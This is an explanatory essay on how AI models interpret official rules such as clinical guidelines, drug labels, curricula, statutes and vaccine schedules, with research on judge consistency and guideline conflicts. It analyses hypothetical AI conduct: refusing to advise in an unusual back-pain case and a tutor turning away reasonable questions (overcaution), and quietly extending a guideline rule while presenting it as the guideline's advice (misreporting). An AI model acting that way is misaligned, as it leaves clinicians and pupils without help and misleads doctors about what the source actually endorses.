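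He and colleagues did not test whether the agreed reading was correct, and they say that consistency doesn't guarantee a match with the rulemaker's intent. The rewriting experiment also used the same model as judge throughout, so it doesn't show that other models, or people, would agree on the new wording. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) contrasts models used for legal interpretation with a human judge, who would compare competing definitions, weigh the policy at stake and justify choosing one of several plausible readings. A panel of models can agree unanimously on a reading without any of them having gone through these steps.

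### Longer texts and human readers

Later work by the same Princeton group suggests that long documents add another problem, because a model may miss a breach of one rule when it assesses many together. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave six models 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's Model Spec and 500 scenarios. Each model assessed the rules one at a time and then all together. In one scenario, an assistant told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a ten-year-old and advised trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a breach when given only the rule against regulated advice, but none when given the full set.

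The verdicts shifted significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the model, and almost always toward leniency. The overall verdict contradicted the separate ones in roughly 10% to 30% of scenarios with two rules and 40% to 80% with all 57. The judges in the stress-testing study were given the whole Model Spec. If this made them more lenient too, that study may have missed some breaches.

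Part of the growth arises because Liao and colleagues treat the rules as broken if any single rule is broken. A judge that wrongly flagged each rule 2% of the time, independently, would report at least one breach in 4% of scenarios with two rules, but in 68% with 57. The inconsistency may therefore come from separate verdicts that are too strict as well as joint verdicts that are too lenient, and the experiment doesn't establish which are correct. Training one of the judges to match its own separate verdicts reduced the inconsistency from 71% to 38%. Rewriting the rules also reduced it, and both revised sets the researchers tested state which rules take priority.

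Some inconsistency comes from how a question is phrased rather than from the text. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (*Prompting from the bench*, 2025) asked 15 models about 138 insurance disputes, most of them over the meaning of an everyday word. A typical question would be whether a policy that covers "landscaping" applies to a contractor who installs an in-ground trampoline. They phrased each question in nine ways, for example by reversing the order of "yes or no" or asking whether the model disagreed that the contractor was covered. Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same answer to all nine phrasings. GPT-4, the most consistent model, gave the same answer to at least eight phrasings in about half of the disputes.

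The contract didn't change when the question was rephrased, so these reversals are failures of the models. Many of the models were small or old, and a question with two negatives can confuse people too. Current models are probably more consistent, but a fair test of a statute would still need to vary the wording of the question and measure how much the answers change before attributing any remaining variation to the statute.

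There is some evidence that models disagree about the same texts as people do. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, wrote 20 university policies on speech, ranging from platitudes about a welcoming environment to precise legal tests. Americans from across the political spectrum, 30 for each policy, applied them to 20 cases based on real campus controversies. If *x* is the average verdict, from 0 (prohibited) to 1 (permitted), the disagreement on a case is

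4*x*(1 − *x*)

so a split of four to one scores 0.64, close to its entropy of 0.72. Simulated raters, which were language models playing students, administrators and so on, ranked the policies in a similar order to the human raters, with a correlation of 0.48. This is only moderate, but it was much better than asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was. These policies look more like official texts than a model spec does, although researchers wrote them for the experiment and no university had to apply them.

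### What carries over to official documents

The findings about vague wording probably apply best to official documents. Three of the five rules that He and colleagues rewrote, those on torture, privacy and freedom of thought, come from Anthropic's paraphrase of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Statutes and curricula contain similar language, such as the duty on England's schools to promote pupils' moral and cultural development. A panel of models would very likely disagree about whether a given lesson does that, but much less about whether a patient has had back pain for 12 weeks.

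These rates are unlikely to carry over to official texts. The stress-testing requests were deliberately difficult, and the statutory construction study concentrated on the rules with the most disagreement. Official texts are usually longer, so their provisions have more chances to interact, but many have institutions that settle doubtful cases. Courts have developed tests for "undue hardship" in bankruptcy, for example, and NICE has committees that can revise an unclear recommendation. A panel that reads only the statute would report ambiguity that the courts have already reduced. If the developer gave the panel the relevant case law, the entropy would probably fall, and the remainder would better estimate how much the law leaves unsettled.

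A sentence that divides a panel of general-purpose models may be clear to its intended reader. A doctor, for example, knows what "exercise" usually means in a back pain guideline. Conversely, models learn from much of the same text, so they may all adopt an everyday reading that a specialist would recognise as wrong. Low entropy among models is therefore weak evidence that practitioners would agree, and a panel of practitioners would be a better check.

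Of the two remedies, rewriting works poorly for official documents. A developer can revise its own model spec at any time, but a clearer version of a statute is no longer what the legislature enacted. Sending the disputed cases to the issuing body could still be useful. Interpretive canons don't change the text, and official documents sometimes include their own. NICE, for example, distinguishes between "offer" and "consider", and a developer could include that reading instruction in a prompt.

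But a canon has to suit the document. Negative implication produced the most agreement on two of the five rules in the table. If judges applied it to England's national curriculum, the entropy would be zero because they would all forbid the lesson on beekeeping, but they would be wrong, since the curriculum omits beekeeping without ruling it out.

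## What happens when legitimate practice falls outside the document?

The document is silent on the beekeeping lesson, so a model needs guidance from somewhere else. A document can also exclude something that practitioners rightly do, as with Fuller's truck in the park. In that case the model has guidance, but following it gives the wrong result.

Clinical guidelines rarely forbid a treatment outright. More often they exclude one by recommending another, so a doctor who chooses differently has departed from the guideline. In *Guideline adherence and implementation of tumor board therapy recommendations*, Krause, Stocker and colleagues (2022) compared 732 recommendations from the tumour board at a university hospital in Leipzig with German guidelines. The board, a weekly meeting where specialists agree on treatment for cancer patients, followed the guidelines fully in 76% of cases and departed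 from them in 16%. Krause and colleagues could not assess the other 8%, mostly because the guidelines had no recommendation, which was true of between 6% and 7% of all cases.

The cases the guidelines did not cover included small bowel cancer and third or fourth attempts at chemotherapy for patients whom doctors no longer expected to cure. About half of the departures from the guidelines happened because the board recommended a clinical trial, and another quarter because the patient had other illnesses. The share due to trials is probably not typical, since Leipzig does a lot of research on stomach and oesophageal cancer. The board also followed the guidelines less often for frail or incurable patients, so the guidelines seem to be least applicable to the sickest people.

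### What a model can do when the guideline is silent

Suppose a woman has had back pain for 20 weeks but can't exercise because she is recovering from a broken hip. The invented recommendation about drug A covers adults whose pain has lasted "despite exercise". She hasn't exercised, and the guideline doesn't mention people who can't.

A model could refuse to advise on her case. That would keep it from giving bad advice, but she would still have back pain. Her doctor probably consulted the model because the case was unusual, so refusing would withhold help when the doctor needs it most.

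The model could apply the nearest rule even though it doesn't fit her case. She has not completed the exercise programme, so she doesn't qualify for drug A, and the model recommends exercise. This recommendation is useless to her, although a judge checking it against the guideline might well give it full marks.

The model could also extend the rule without saying so, treating "unable to exercise" as equivalent to "exercise didn't help" and presenting drug A as the guideline's advice. Drug A may be the best treatment available, but the doctor now believes that a medical society has endorsed it for patients like this one, and will probably check the advice less carefully. The society's committee may never have considered such patients, and the society doesn't find out about the gap in its guideline.

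Or the model could tell the doctor that the guideline does not cover patients who can't exercise, offer its own reasoning separately, and leave the decision to the doctor. Human agents sometimes have to do something similar. Kolt and colleagues point out that agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, can require an agent to ask the principal for clarification.

Deferring is the most honest of these responses, but it has drawbacks. It takes up the doctor's time, and it requires someone to defer to, which a patient using a chatbot at three in the morning may not have. The model can also report a gap that doesn't exist, for example if retrieval missed a chapter on fractures. And since every patient differs in some way from those the text describes, a model that defers at each small difference will hardly ever answer.

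The choices are much the same when a guideline excludes the right treatment, except that extending the rule quietly becomes breaking it quietly.

### Prescribing outside the label

Drug labels give some idea of how much ordinary practice a strict reading would stop. A label approved by the US Food and Drug Administration lists a drug's indications, the conditions it is approved to treat, and its contraindications, the situations where its risks outweigh its benefits. American doctors may legally prescribe a drug off-label, for a condition the label doesn't list. Off-label use is therefore a case of silence, unlike contraindicated use, which the label excludes.

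Blankart and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use*, compared about 1.6 million American outpatient prescriptions from 2016 to 2021 with the patients' medical conditions. They found that 25% were off-label, even when a prescription counted as on-label if the patient had any condition for which the drug was approved. When they considered only the condition linked to the prescription, the figure rose to about 43%. They also found that 54% of prescriptions went to patients with at least one condition listed as a contraindication for the drug. An assistant that accepted only prescriptions that were both on-label and free of contraindications would block two-thirds of them.

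These figures are rough. The conditions came from household interviews, so a forgotten diagnosis could make a normal prescription look off-label. The contraindication count also does not distinguish mild cases of a listed condition from severe ones.

Off-label prescribing is even more common for children. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Off‑label and unapproved pediatric drug utilization*, combined 45 studies of children in hospital and found that 56% of prescriptions were off-label or for unlicensed drugs. *Off-label use of psychotropic drugs in youth* reports that 55% of psychiatric prescriptions for children and adolescents in Norway in 2019 were off-label. Excluding medicines for hyperactivity, which nearly always had approval, the share was over 90%. If an AI assistant insisted on following the label, a children's doctor would have to stop using the assistant.

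But a common practice isn't necessarily a good one. Trazodone has been approved in the United States since 1981, but only for depression. *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* (Kadiyala, Chenoweth and Watanabe, 2025) estimates that at least 85% of the 2019 prescriptions were for something else, often insomnia or anxiety, where its value is uncertain. Blankart and Lichtenberg also cite an earlier study which found that most off-label uses had little or no scientific support. A model trained on what doctors prescribe would learn the unsupported uses along with the good ones.

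A label is also a different document from a clinical guideline. NICE sometimes recommends off-label uses, so these percentages don't measure how often doctors depart from guidelines.

### How many departures are justified

For guidelines, the more useful studies assess whether each departure was reasonable. Global Family Doctor's *Medical exceptions to quality measures are usually justified* (2010) summarises a US study of this kind by Persell and colleagues. Doctors used a computer system to record a medical reason whenever they thought a patient should be exempt from one of 16 quality measures. A panel of other doctors then reviewed 614 of these exceptions and judged 93.6% appropriate, 3.1% inappropriate and the rest uncertain.

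In an Austrian study, however, most departures from guidelines were the doctor's mistake. Fürthauer, Flamm and Sönnichsen (2013), in *Patient and physician related factors of adherence to evidence based guidelines*, visited 58 general practitioners and made 1,224 checks on 501 patients, for example on whether people with cardiovascular disease were taking a statin. Treatment departed from the guideline in 205 checks. In 61.5% of these, the general practitioner wrongly judged that the guideline did not recommend the treatment. About 30% of the departures had other causes, such as side effects or a patient who didn't want the drug.

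The Austrian study may overcount errors a little, because Fürthauer and colleagues recorded a mistake whenever a doctor answered that a drug was "not indicated", and some of those doctors may have deliberately disagreed with the guideline. But the main reason for the difference is probably what each study counted. The Austrian team looked for every departure, whereas the American panel saw only exceptions that a doctor had noticed and written down, which would exclude cases where the doctor forgot about statins.

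This suggests that departures with a stated reason deserve more trust than departures in general. That may be less true of language models, which can write a plausible reason for almost anything. Someone would still have to check the reasons. In the American study, a check took under five minutes, but the panel did 65 checks for every patient whose care changed as a result.

Departures from guidelines matter more because many recommendations lack strong evidence. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology* (Gomes, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) examined nearly 11,000 recommendations in 76 heart guidelines from 2013 to 2024. Only 14.1% had the top grade of evidence, which requires several randomised trials or one large one, and 46% rested on expert opinion. Nevertheless, the societies gave 49% of the recommendations their strongest wording. The share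 with top-grade evidence has hardly changed over time and was 16.2% in 2024.

The share of recommendations with the highest level of evidence varies across other specialties. *Levels of evidence and grades of recommendation* reports a share of 30% among 1,823 recommendations in European cancer guidelines. In heart and chest surgery the share is 7%, according to *Assessing the Evidence Behind Guidelines in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, partly because trials of operations are hard to run.

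Some guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion rather than trials. They may still be right, and a committee of specialists will often know better than one doctor. But a specialist who disagrees with such a recommendation for a particular patient is also offering an expert opinion, and has the advantage of having met the patient. A model that treats every recommendation as equally firm misses the difference between expert opinion and trial evidence, even though heart guidelines print the grade of evidence beside each recommendation.

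### Staying inside the course

Some tutoring systems are allowed to discuss only what their course covers. *An Experience Report on a Pedagogically Controlled, Curriculum-Constrained AI Tutor* (Happe, Fuchß and colleagues, 2025) describes the RockStartIT tutor, built for an online course in which German pupils aged 14 to 16 learn programming by investigating why bees are dying. The course is the developers' own, but they could constrain a tutor to a national curriculum in the same way.

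The team divided the course material into labelled sections for tasks, hints, explanations and solutions, and marked the solutions as not to be given out. The prompt requires GPT-4o to use "ALWAYS and only" this material and to answer only questions relevant to the course. If a pupil asks how beekeepers treat a sick hive and the material doesn't explain it, the tutor should decline to answer, even though a teacher would probably be pleased that the pupil had asked.

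The constraint has some advantages. A tutor that keeps to checked material is less likely to invent facts, and it won't introduce subjects that confuse a beginner. Happe and colleagues report that thirteen people who tried such a tutor for 30 to 45 minutes rated its usefulness at 3.7 out of 5 on average. The participants particularly liked that it kept to the course.

Some learners found the answers too generic or overly cautious. Happe and colleagues attribute this to the tutor giving hints instead of solutions, so it isn't clear evidence against the limit on content. One participant said it was sometimes unclear how much the tutor knew. A plain statement that the course didn't cover a question might have helped. The participants were adults, with an average age of about 28. The team kept no record of the conversations, so nobody can count how often the tutor turned away a reasonable question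 or broke the rule by answering from general knowledge.

A student can also solve a problem correctly with a method other than the one taught. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compares a model's grades for mathematical proofs with those of human teaching assistants. Graduate and undergraduate assistants gave the same grade for the quality of a solution 87% of the time, but the model agreed with the graduate assistants only 67% of the time. Sometimes it lowered a grade because the student's approach differed a lot from the instructor's solution. It also penalised students for skipping steps that the course allowed them to skip and was stricter about what counted as a major error, so unfamiliar methods explain only part of the disagreement.

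Even a difference in notation can cause an answer to be marked incorrectly. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2025), a model that compared answers with a reference mismarked 6.3% of them, in some cases because the answer and the reference gave the same value in different forms, 2/4 and 0.5. Other models had written the answers, so the error rate might be higher or lower for pupils' work.

A developer can tell the grader to accept other methods. The prompt in *RefGrader* (2025), a system for marking competition proofs, includes checks that an alternative step is valid and fits the rest of the argument. But an incomplete alternative step gets no credit, even if the main idea is right.

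England's national mathematics test for 11-year-olds has a similar rule for long multiplication. A correct answer earns both marks whatever the method, but a pupil who makes a slip can earn one mark only by using a formal written method. This is defensible because the curriculum requires schools to teach formal methods, and the test partly checks whether pupils have learned them. A grading model therefore needs more than a reference solution, which doesn't show whether a question tests the method or the result.

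### Unwritten practice in law and at work

Legal systems cope with some badly fitting rules by not punishing certain breaches. British police guidance, for instance, suggests that officers normally take action against speeding drivers only from 10% plus 2 miles per hour above the limit, which is 35 in a 30 zone. A self-driving car loses little by staying at 30. But when it can make room for an ambulance only by mounting the pavement, obeying the law could lead to a death. In 2018 the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission asked the public whether self-driving cars should be able to mount the pavement in such cases. A human driver can do so and trust that no one will prosecute, but a manufacturer has to decide beforehand, and programming the car to do it would put an intention to break the law in writing.

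Some exceptions are part of the law itself. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, justifies an otherwise criminal act if it is necessary to avoid a greater harm, as long as the legislature has not plainly ruled this out. For example, a hiker caught in a blizzard may break into an empty cabin. If a developer gives a model only the law on trespass, the model will classify the break-in as a crime, even though the law as a whole permits it.

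But courts apply the defence of necessity narrowly, and only after the event. In 1884 English judges refused it to two shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten their cabin boy. A model that accepted every user's claim of an emergency would also be easy to manipulate.

The law also does not prohibit some conduct that almost everyone considers wrong. In England and most American states, a passer-by who watches a stranger's child drown in a shallow pond usually commits no crime. Kolt and colleagues accept this kind of limit. They call legal compliance a "lower bound" for AI systems and expect other approaches to alignment to supply the rest. If the law were a model's only specification, the model could comply perfectly and still behave very badly.

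Work-to-rule strikes, in which workers do exactly what the rules require and no more, are perhaps the best evidence of how much organisations depend on unwritten practice. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott describes Parisian taxi drivers who stopped traffic by obeying every provision of the traffic code. Traffic normally moves because drivers judge which provisions to observe.

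In 1972, British railway workers followed their rule book in order to disrupt the trains, and the Court of Appeal decided that this breached their contracts of employment. The judges gave different reasons, but one held that the contracts contained an implied term that employees may not follow instructions in a wholly unreasonable way. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say a robot's reward function lacks implied terms of this sort.

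Taxi drivers in a work-to-rule strike want to cause trouble, so they choose the readings of the rules that cause the most. A model that follows the text sincerely should do less damage. But one driver who reads the rules too literally inconveniences only a few passengers. The strike works because all the drivers do it on the same day, and copies of a widely used model would all do it every day.

### Scoring a justified departure

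The adherence studies described earlier mostly count any departure as an error, which can be misleading. Suppose a guideline is right for 900 of 1,000 patients, and the other 100 need something different. Model A always follows the guideline. Model B wrongly departs from it for 20 of the 900, chooses the correct alternative for 80 of the 100, and otherwise follows it. Model B's adherence is 90%, compared with 100% for Model A, but it is right for 960 patients rather than 900.

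| | Guideline right (900 cases) | Departure right (100 cases) | Adherence | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | follows in 900 | follows in 100 | 100% | 90% |
| Model B | follows in 880 | follows in 20 | 90% | 96% |

Model A scores ten points higher on adherence, but it gives the wrong treatment to 100 patients, compared with 40 for Model B. Training Model B for adherence would make it behave more like Model A.

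The result depends on how well Model B picks its exceptions. Let *q* be the share of cases in which a departure is right, *b* the share of those in which the model departs, and *a* the share of the remaining cases in which it departs wrongly. Then

correctness = (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*) + *qb*

A model that never departs scores 1 − *q*, so departing improves the score only if

*qb* > (1 − *q*)*a*

When *q* is 10%, *b* must be more than nine times *a*. Model B easily meets this condition, since its *b* is 80% and its *a* is 2.2%. If it had departed wrongly for 80 of the 900 patients instead of 20, the two models would tie.

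Exceptions may be rarer than this in routine care. In the Austrian study, departures that didn't come from a doctor's misjudgement made up about 5% of all the checks. If all of those were right and there were no others, *b* would have to be more than 19 times *a*. Wrongly departing from the guideline may also do more harm than wrongly following it. In the example, Model A wrongly follows the guideline 100 times, while Model B makes 20 errors of each kind. Model A is therefore the better choice if a wrong departure is more than four times as harmful as wrongly following the guideline.

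Health services have faced the same scoring problem with human doctors. The UK's payment scheme for general practitioners let them exclude patients from the calculation when a target made no sense, such as tight cholesterol control for someone dying of lung cancer. Similarly, *Effects of a computerised guideline support tool on child healthcare professionals’ response*, a trial concerning suspected child abuse, found higher adherence than earlier research had suggested once it allowed for intentional departures from the guideline.

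This correction solves only half of the problem. If reviewers removed Model B's 80 justified departures from the count, its adherence would rise to 900 out of 920, or 98%. Model A would still score 100%, because the correction doesn't penalise it for wrongly following the guideline with 100 patients. To penalise those errors, someone has to judge what was right for every patient, including those for whom the model followed the guideline.

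### Can models tell when to depart?

The example assumes that Model B recognises 80 of the 100 exceptions. A real model may recognise far fewer, and fewer than a clinician would. If so, a developer might reasonably prefer Model A, since its errors are at least predictable and come from a guideline that doctors can read.

Many exceptions depend more on information than on medical judgement. *Evidence-based cancer care* (Leonhardt, Lanzenberger and colleagues, 2024) reviewed tumour board recommendations for 579 patients at an Austrian community hospital and found 60 major departures from guidelines. In 24 of these the patient had refused the treatment, and in nine the reason was the patient's condition, for example because surgery was impossible. Any competent model could handle a refusal it knew about. But clinicians usually learn of refusals in conversation, and Chen and colleagues found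 that models made far fewer correct decisions when they had to ask for the facts.

Other exceptions do take judgement, which may be hard to teach. Before developing their rubrics, Lyu and colleagues tried training a small Qwen3 model on good answers to 3,000 HealthBench questions. Its score on those questions rose from 41% to about 52%, but it showed no lasting improvement on 2,000 similar questions. They concluded that the model had memorised the criteria without learning to apply them to new cases. A model trained on examples of justified departures could likewise recognise the exceptions it has seen but miss new ones. Lyu and colleagues got better results with rubrics and reinforcement learning, and larger models may generalise better.

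The labels would also be a problem. Lyu and colleagues' physicians often disagreed about which of two answers was better, and they would probably disagree even more about whether a departure from a guideline was justified, since guideline committees haven't settled those cases.

Clinicians are not a perfect standard either, as the Austrian general practitioners show. A model that reminded them of forgotten statins would have prevented many wrong departures from the guidelines, even if it could not identify when a departure was right.

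Some evidence from real clinics supports using a model in this way. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, reported on an assistant adapted to Kenyan practice that checked clinicians' decisions during visits and warned them of possible errors. The study covered 39,849 visits. In the sample that physicians reviewed, clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment than those without it. Clinicians could overrule its warnings, so it didn't have to recognise every exception itself. The result is encouraging for a model that points out departures and lets a clinician judge them, but it provides little evidence about how well a model would choose its own departures.

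## What happens when official documents contradict one another?

Sometimes two official documents apply to the same case, and a doctor cannot follow one without departing from the other. An AI model required to follow such documents must then choose between them, show both, or answer from whichever one it happens to retrieve.

### Two American vaccine schedules

In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes a schedule of childhood vaccines, normally on the advice of an outside panel, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of diseases covered by routine vaccination for all children from 17 to 11 without consulting the panel. Vaccines against influenza, rotavirus and hepatitis A, among others, moved to "shared clinical decision-making", where parents decide together with a doctor. The American Academy of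 Pediatrics, the professional association of children's doctors, kept its own schedule, which covers 18 diseases. The difference between 17 and 18 probably comes from how diseases are counted, because the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Delivers Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026) also lists 18 for the CDC's 2024 schedule.

States had usually followed the CDC's recommendations. The health policy organisation KFF found that by 20 January 2026, 28 of them (counting Washington, DC) had announced that they would not do so for at least some childhood vaccines (Kates and Bell, *State Recommendations for Routine Childhood Vaccines*, 2026). Most of the 28 said they would follow the American Academy of Pediatrics, though Alaska and Mississippi departed from the CDC only on hepatitis B. By 4 May the number had risen to 30, and 27 of those had stopped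 relying on the CDC for any childhood vaccine (KFF, *Reliance on Sources Other Than CDC/ACIP for State Childhood Vaccine Recommendations*, 2026).

The Academy and other medical groups had already sued over earlier changes, and they added the January schedule to their case. On 16 March, a federal judge found that the CDC had probably broken administrative procedure law by bypassing its panel, and he put the January schedule on hold (Murphy, 2026, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*). He also suspended the health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s appointments to the panel and all the new members' votes, according to KFF's *The Court’s Opening Shot on Federal Vaccine Policy Changes*. The government's appeal is about the appointments, according to Georgetown Law's *American Academy of Pediatrics et al v Kennedy et al*. In early October, the appeal judges seemed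 puzzled about the legal basis for that part of the order, Law360 reported in *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*.

On 10 August, President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026), which lists the same 11 diseases. The CDC and its panel would have to act before the list took effect, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s Executive Order Means for Childhood Vaccinations*, which still gave the current number as 17. A developer who wanted a model to follow "the US childhood schedule" that month could therefore have picked the CDC's older schedule, the president's list or the Academy's schedule. A search for the newest federal document would have found the president's list, which was not yet in effect.

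The Academy recommends the flu vaccine for a healthy four-year-old, whereas the January schedule has no default and the parents decide with their doctor. A doctor can satisfy both documents by discussing the vaccine and giving it if the parents agree, so in the notation used earlier, D₁(s) ∩ D₂(s) is not empty. But if a parent asks a chatbot whether the vaccine is recommended, the chatbot can only answer, and the two documents support different answers. The executive order also recommends giving each vaccine at a separate visit as far as feasible, which even a doctor would struggle to combine with ordinary practice, because American babies normally get several vaccines at their two-month check-up.

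No one seems to have published a test of which schedule chatbots give. A fairly simple test could give chatbots the same question from parents in different states and record whether each answer names the body whose advice it gives.

### Finding conflicts with logic

Most contradictions between guidelines are less visible than the vaccine dispute, which was front-page news. In *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, Xie and Du (2026) systematically searched for them in 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, drugs that make the kidneys pass more sugar into the urine. Doctors first used these drugs for type 2 diabetes and now also prescribe them for heart failure and chronic kidney disease, so several specialist societies have written guidelines on them.

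A language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, translated the recommendations about drugs into logic in three steps. It matched the medical terms to standard codes, turned each term into a statement that is true or false of a patient ("insulin" became "takes insulin"), and combined the statements into rules of the form

*C* ⇒ *A*

where *C* is a condition on the patient and *A* is what to do with a drug.

One of the researchers, trained in both medicine and data science, checked 565 of these rules and found 80.1% exactly right. Of the 111 errors, 63 came from lost context. For example, a recommendation under the heading "Treatment for T2DM" (type 2 diabetes) might lose the condition that the patient has diabetes, and so apply to everyone. In another 23, the model misidentified a drug or other term. It distorted a condition in 14, for instance by dropping an exclusion, and changed the direction or strength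 of the advice in nine, as when "should be considered" became "recommend". The researchers corrected the errors before counting conflicts.

They then gave the rules to Z3, a solver, which is a program that works out whether any combination of values can make a set of statements true. For two rules with conditions *C*₁ and *C*₂, it can answer three questions:

- Can a patient meet both conditions? (Is *C*₁ ∧ *C*₂ satisfiable?)
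- Can a patient meet *C*₁ but not *C*₂? (Is *C*₁ ∧ ¬*C*₂ satisfiable?)
- Can a patient meet *C*₂ but not *C*₁? (Is *C*₂ ∧ ¬*C*₁ satisfiable?)

If no patient can meet the conditions of both rules, the rules never conflict. Otherwise, the answers show whether the two groups of patients are identical, whether one contains the other, or whether they only partly overlap. Xie and Du sorted pairs of rules with incompatible advice in this way. In the table, kidney function means the estimated filtration rate, which is about 90 or more in a healthy young adult.

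| Conflict | Groups of patients | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Identical | 37 | Kidney function below 15 or on dialysis: continue the SGLT2 inhibitor, or stop it |
| General and specific | One inside the other | 115 | Kidney function below 45: avoid metformin. Below 30: metformin is contraindicated |
| Local | Partly overlapping | 2,442 | Diabetes with kidney function of 30–45: recommend an SGLT2 inhibitor. Low blood pressure with symptoms: contraindicated |

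Local conflicts make up 94% of these pairs. (The paper gives 90.6%, which doesn't match its own counts.) These conflicts appear only in patients who meet both conditions, so a society that writes guidelines for one disease at a time can easily miss them.

Consider a man with type 2 diabetes, a kidney function of 38 and blood pressure so low that he gets dizzy when he stands up. He meets the conditions of both rules in the last row. One recommends the drug to protect his kidneys, and the other rules it out because it could lower his blood pressure further. Neither rule is a special case of the other, since many patients meet the conditions of only one. Xie and Du call this conflict a deadlock between long-term kidney protection and immediate safety, and conclude that an AI system needs a hierarchy of medical problems to settle it.

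A doctor could probably reconcile the two rules, which conflict only if read as applying at the same time and without exceptions. Guideline writers generally assume that a recommendation applies unless something rules the drug out, so the doctor would follow the warning for now. The doctor might then look for the cause of the low blood pressure, perhaps reduce another medicine, and start the SGLT2 inhibitor once the dizziness has gone.

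If *m* rules recommend a drug and *n* rules warn against it, and their conditions can occur together, they can produce up to *m* × *n* local conflicts. Fifty recommendations and 49 warnings could therefore produce 2,450. The definition also doesn't require the two rules in a pair to come from different guidelines. The 2,442 pairs may therefore contain a few dozen ordinary contraindications, counted many times over, along with some real dilemmas. The count also doesn't measure how many patients are affected.

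The examples of general and specific rules are even less worrying. Under either rule, a patient with a kidney function of 25 should not take metformin, so a doctor who withholds it complies with both. Xie and Du's categories include such differences in strength as well as outright contradictions. The 37 direct conflicts are rarer but harder to dismiss when one guideline recommends continuing a drug and another recommends stopping it.

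### Can language models spot the conflicts themselves?

Xie and Du also tested whether language models could find conflicts without a solver. They used 226 pairs of rules, of which 97 conflicted, and reported F1 scores. F1 combines precision *P*, the share of flagged pairs that really conflict, with recall *R*, the share of real conflicts that get flagged:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is low if either is low, so a system can't score well by flagging every pair or only the clearest one. GPT-5 had a precision of 0.75 but found only 18 of the 97 conflicts, a recall of 0.186, which gave it an F1 of 0.298. The solver method had an F1 of 0.861, with a precision of 0.826 and a recall of 0.898, even though nobody had corrected its translation errors for this test.

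DeepSeek-V3.1 found eight conflicts on its own. It did far better in the solver method, where it only had to translate and a program did the comparing.

The test probably exaggerates the difference, however. Xie and Du took the pairs from their own system's output and had clinicians correct them, so the test was unlikely to include conflicts that the system had missed. Only 20 of the 97 were local conflicts, because the researchers reduced the number of examples of common types. The other 77 came from categories that include mere differences in strength, and a model could reasonably see no conflict between "avoid metformin" and "metformin is contraindicated". GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models may do better. Even so, missing four conflicts in five is a serious weakness in a system that retrieves passages from several guidelines and combines them into one answer.

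### Disagreement about a single disease

Guidelines also differ when they cover the same condition. Xie and Du cite a 2025 review by Bredehorst and colleagues of guidelines for preventing a first heart attack or stroke in primary care. The reviewers grouped similar recommendations into 124 clusters. Only 44 clusters (35%) contained consistent recommendations, and four (3%) contained highly consistent ones.

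That result is not necessarily worse than the 37 direct conflicts over SGLT2 inhibitors, because the two studies measure different things. Recommendations can be inconsistent without being contradictory, for example if two societies recommend the same drug starting at different ages or with different strength. Xie and Du treat the review as evidence of conflict, which is a stronger reading than the numbers support. The Chinese guidelines also came from branches of one medical association and related societies, which may agree with one another more than unconnected bodies do.

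An inconsistency that a doctor could manage can still be a problem for a model. Suppose one guideline recommends a drug from age 40 and another from age 50. A doctor can reasonably follow either for a patient of 45, but a model that retrieves one guideline on Monday and the other on Tuesday will give the same patient opposite advice.

### How law decides which rule wins

Lawyers have three traditional rules for resolving contradictions between laws. A higher law overrides a lower one, so in the United States a valid federal statute overrides a conflicting state statute. A later law overrides an earlier one of the same rank, and a specific law overrides a general one.

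These rules can conflict. In 1934, Congress gave Native Americans preference for jobs in the Bureau of Indian Affairs, and in 1972 it banned racial discrimination in most federal employment. The later law seemed to abolish the preference, but in *Morton v. Mancari* (1974) the Supreme Court upheld it, partly because a specific statute normally survives a later general one unless the legislature clearly intended otherwise.

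Developers already use similar rules. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by the authority they come from, and SpecAlign breaks some ties in favour of the more detailed rule. The SGLT2 study shows that such rules would help little with clinical guidelines. Preferring the more specific rule can settle only the 115 pairs in which one group of patients lies inside the other, about 4% of the total. It can't settle the case of the man with kidney disease and low blood pressure, because neither rule is more specific. Preferring the later guideline would make his treatment depend on which society happened to publish last. Ranking the guidelines by authority would not help either, because a cardiology society does not outrank a kidney society.

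Law and medicine get their authority in different ways. A statute is valid because a legislature with the power to enact it did so, and when two statutes conflict, a rule about rank or date determines what the law is. A clinical guideline is worth following because its advice is likely to help patients. A medical society's rank has no effect on whether a drug works, so a precedence rule could resolve a conflict between guidelines and still select the wrong treatment.

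In the vaccine case, Murphy had the authority to decide which federal schedule was in force, and he decided it on procedural grounds. He did not rule on whether every child should have the rotavirus vaccine, and the Academy would not have changed its medical advice if he had decided the other way. The CDC's schedule has some legal weight that the Academy's lacks, because it helps determine which vaccines insurers and government programmes cover. Kennedy has also warned that recommendations outside the official list lack protection from liability under a 1986 law. These are good reasons for a doctor to know what the CDC recommends, but they are not medical evidence.

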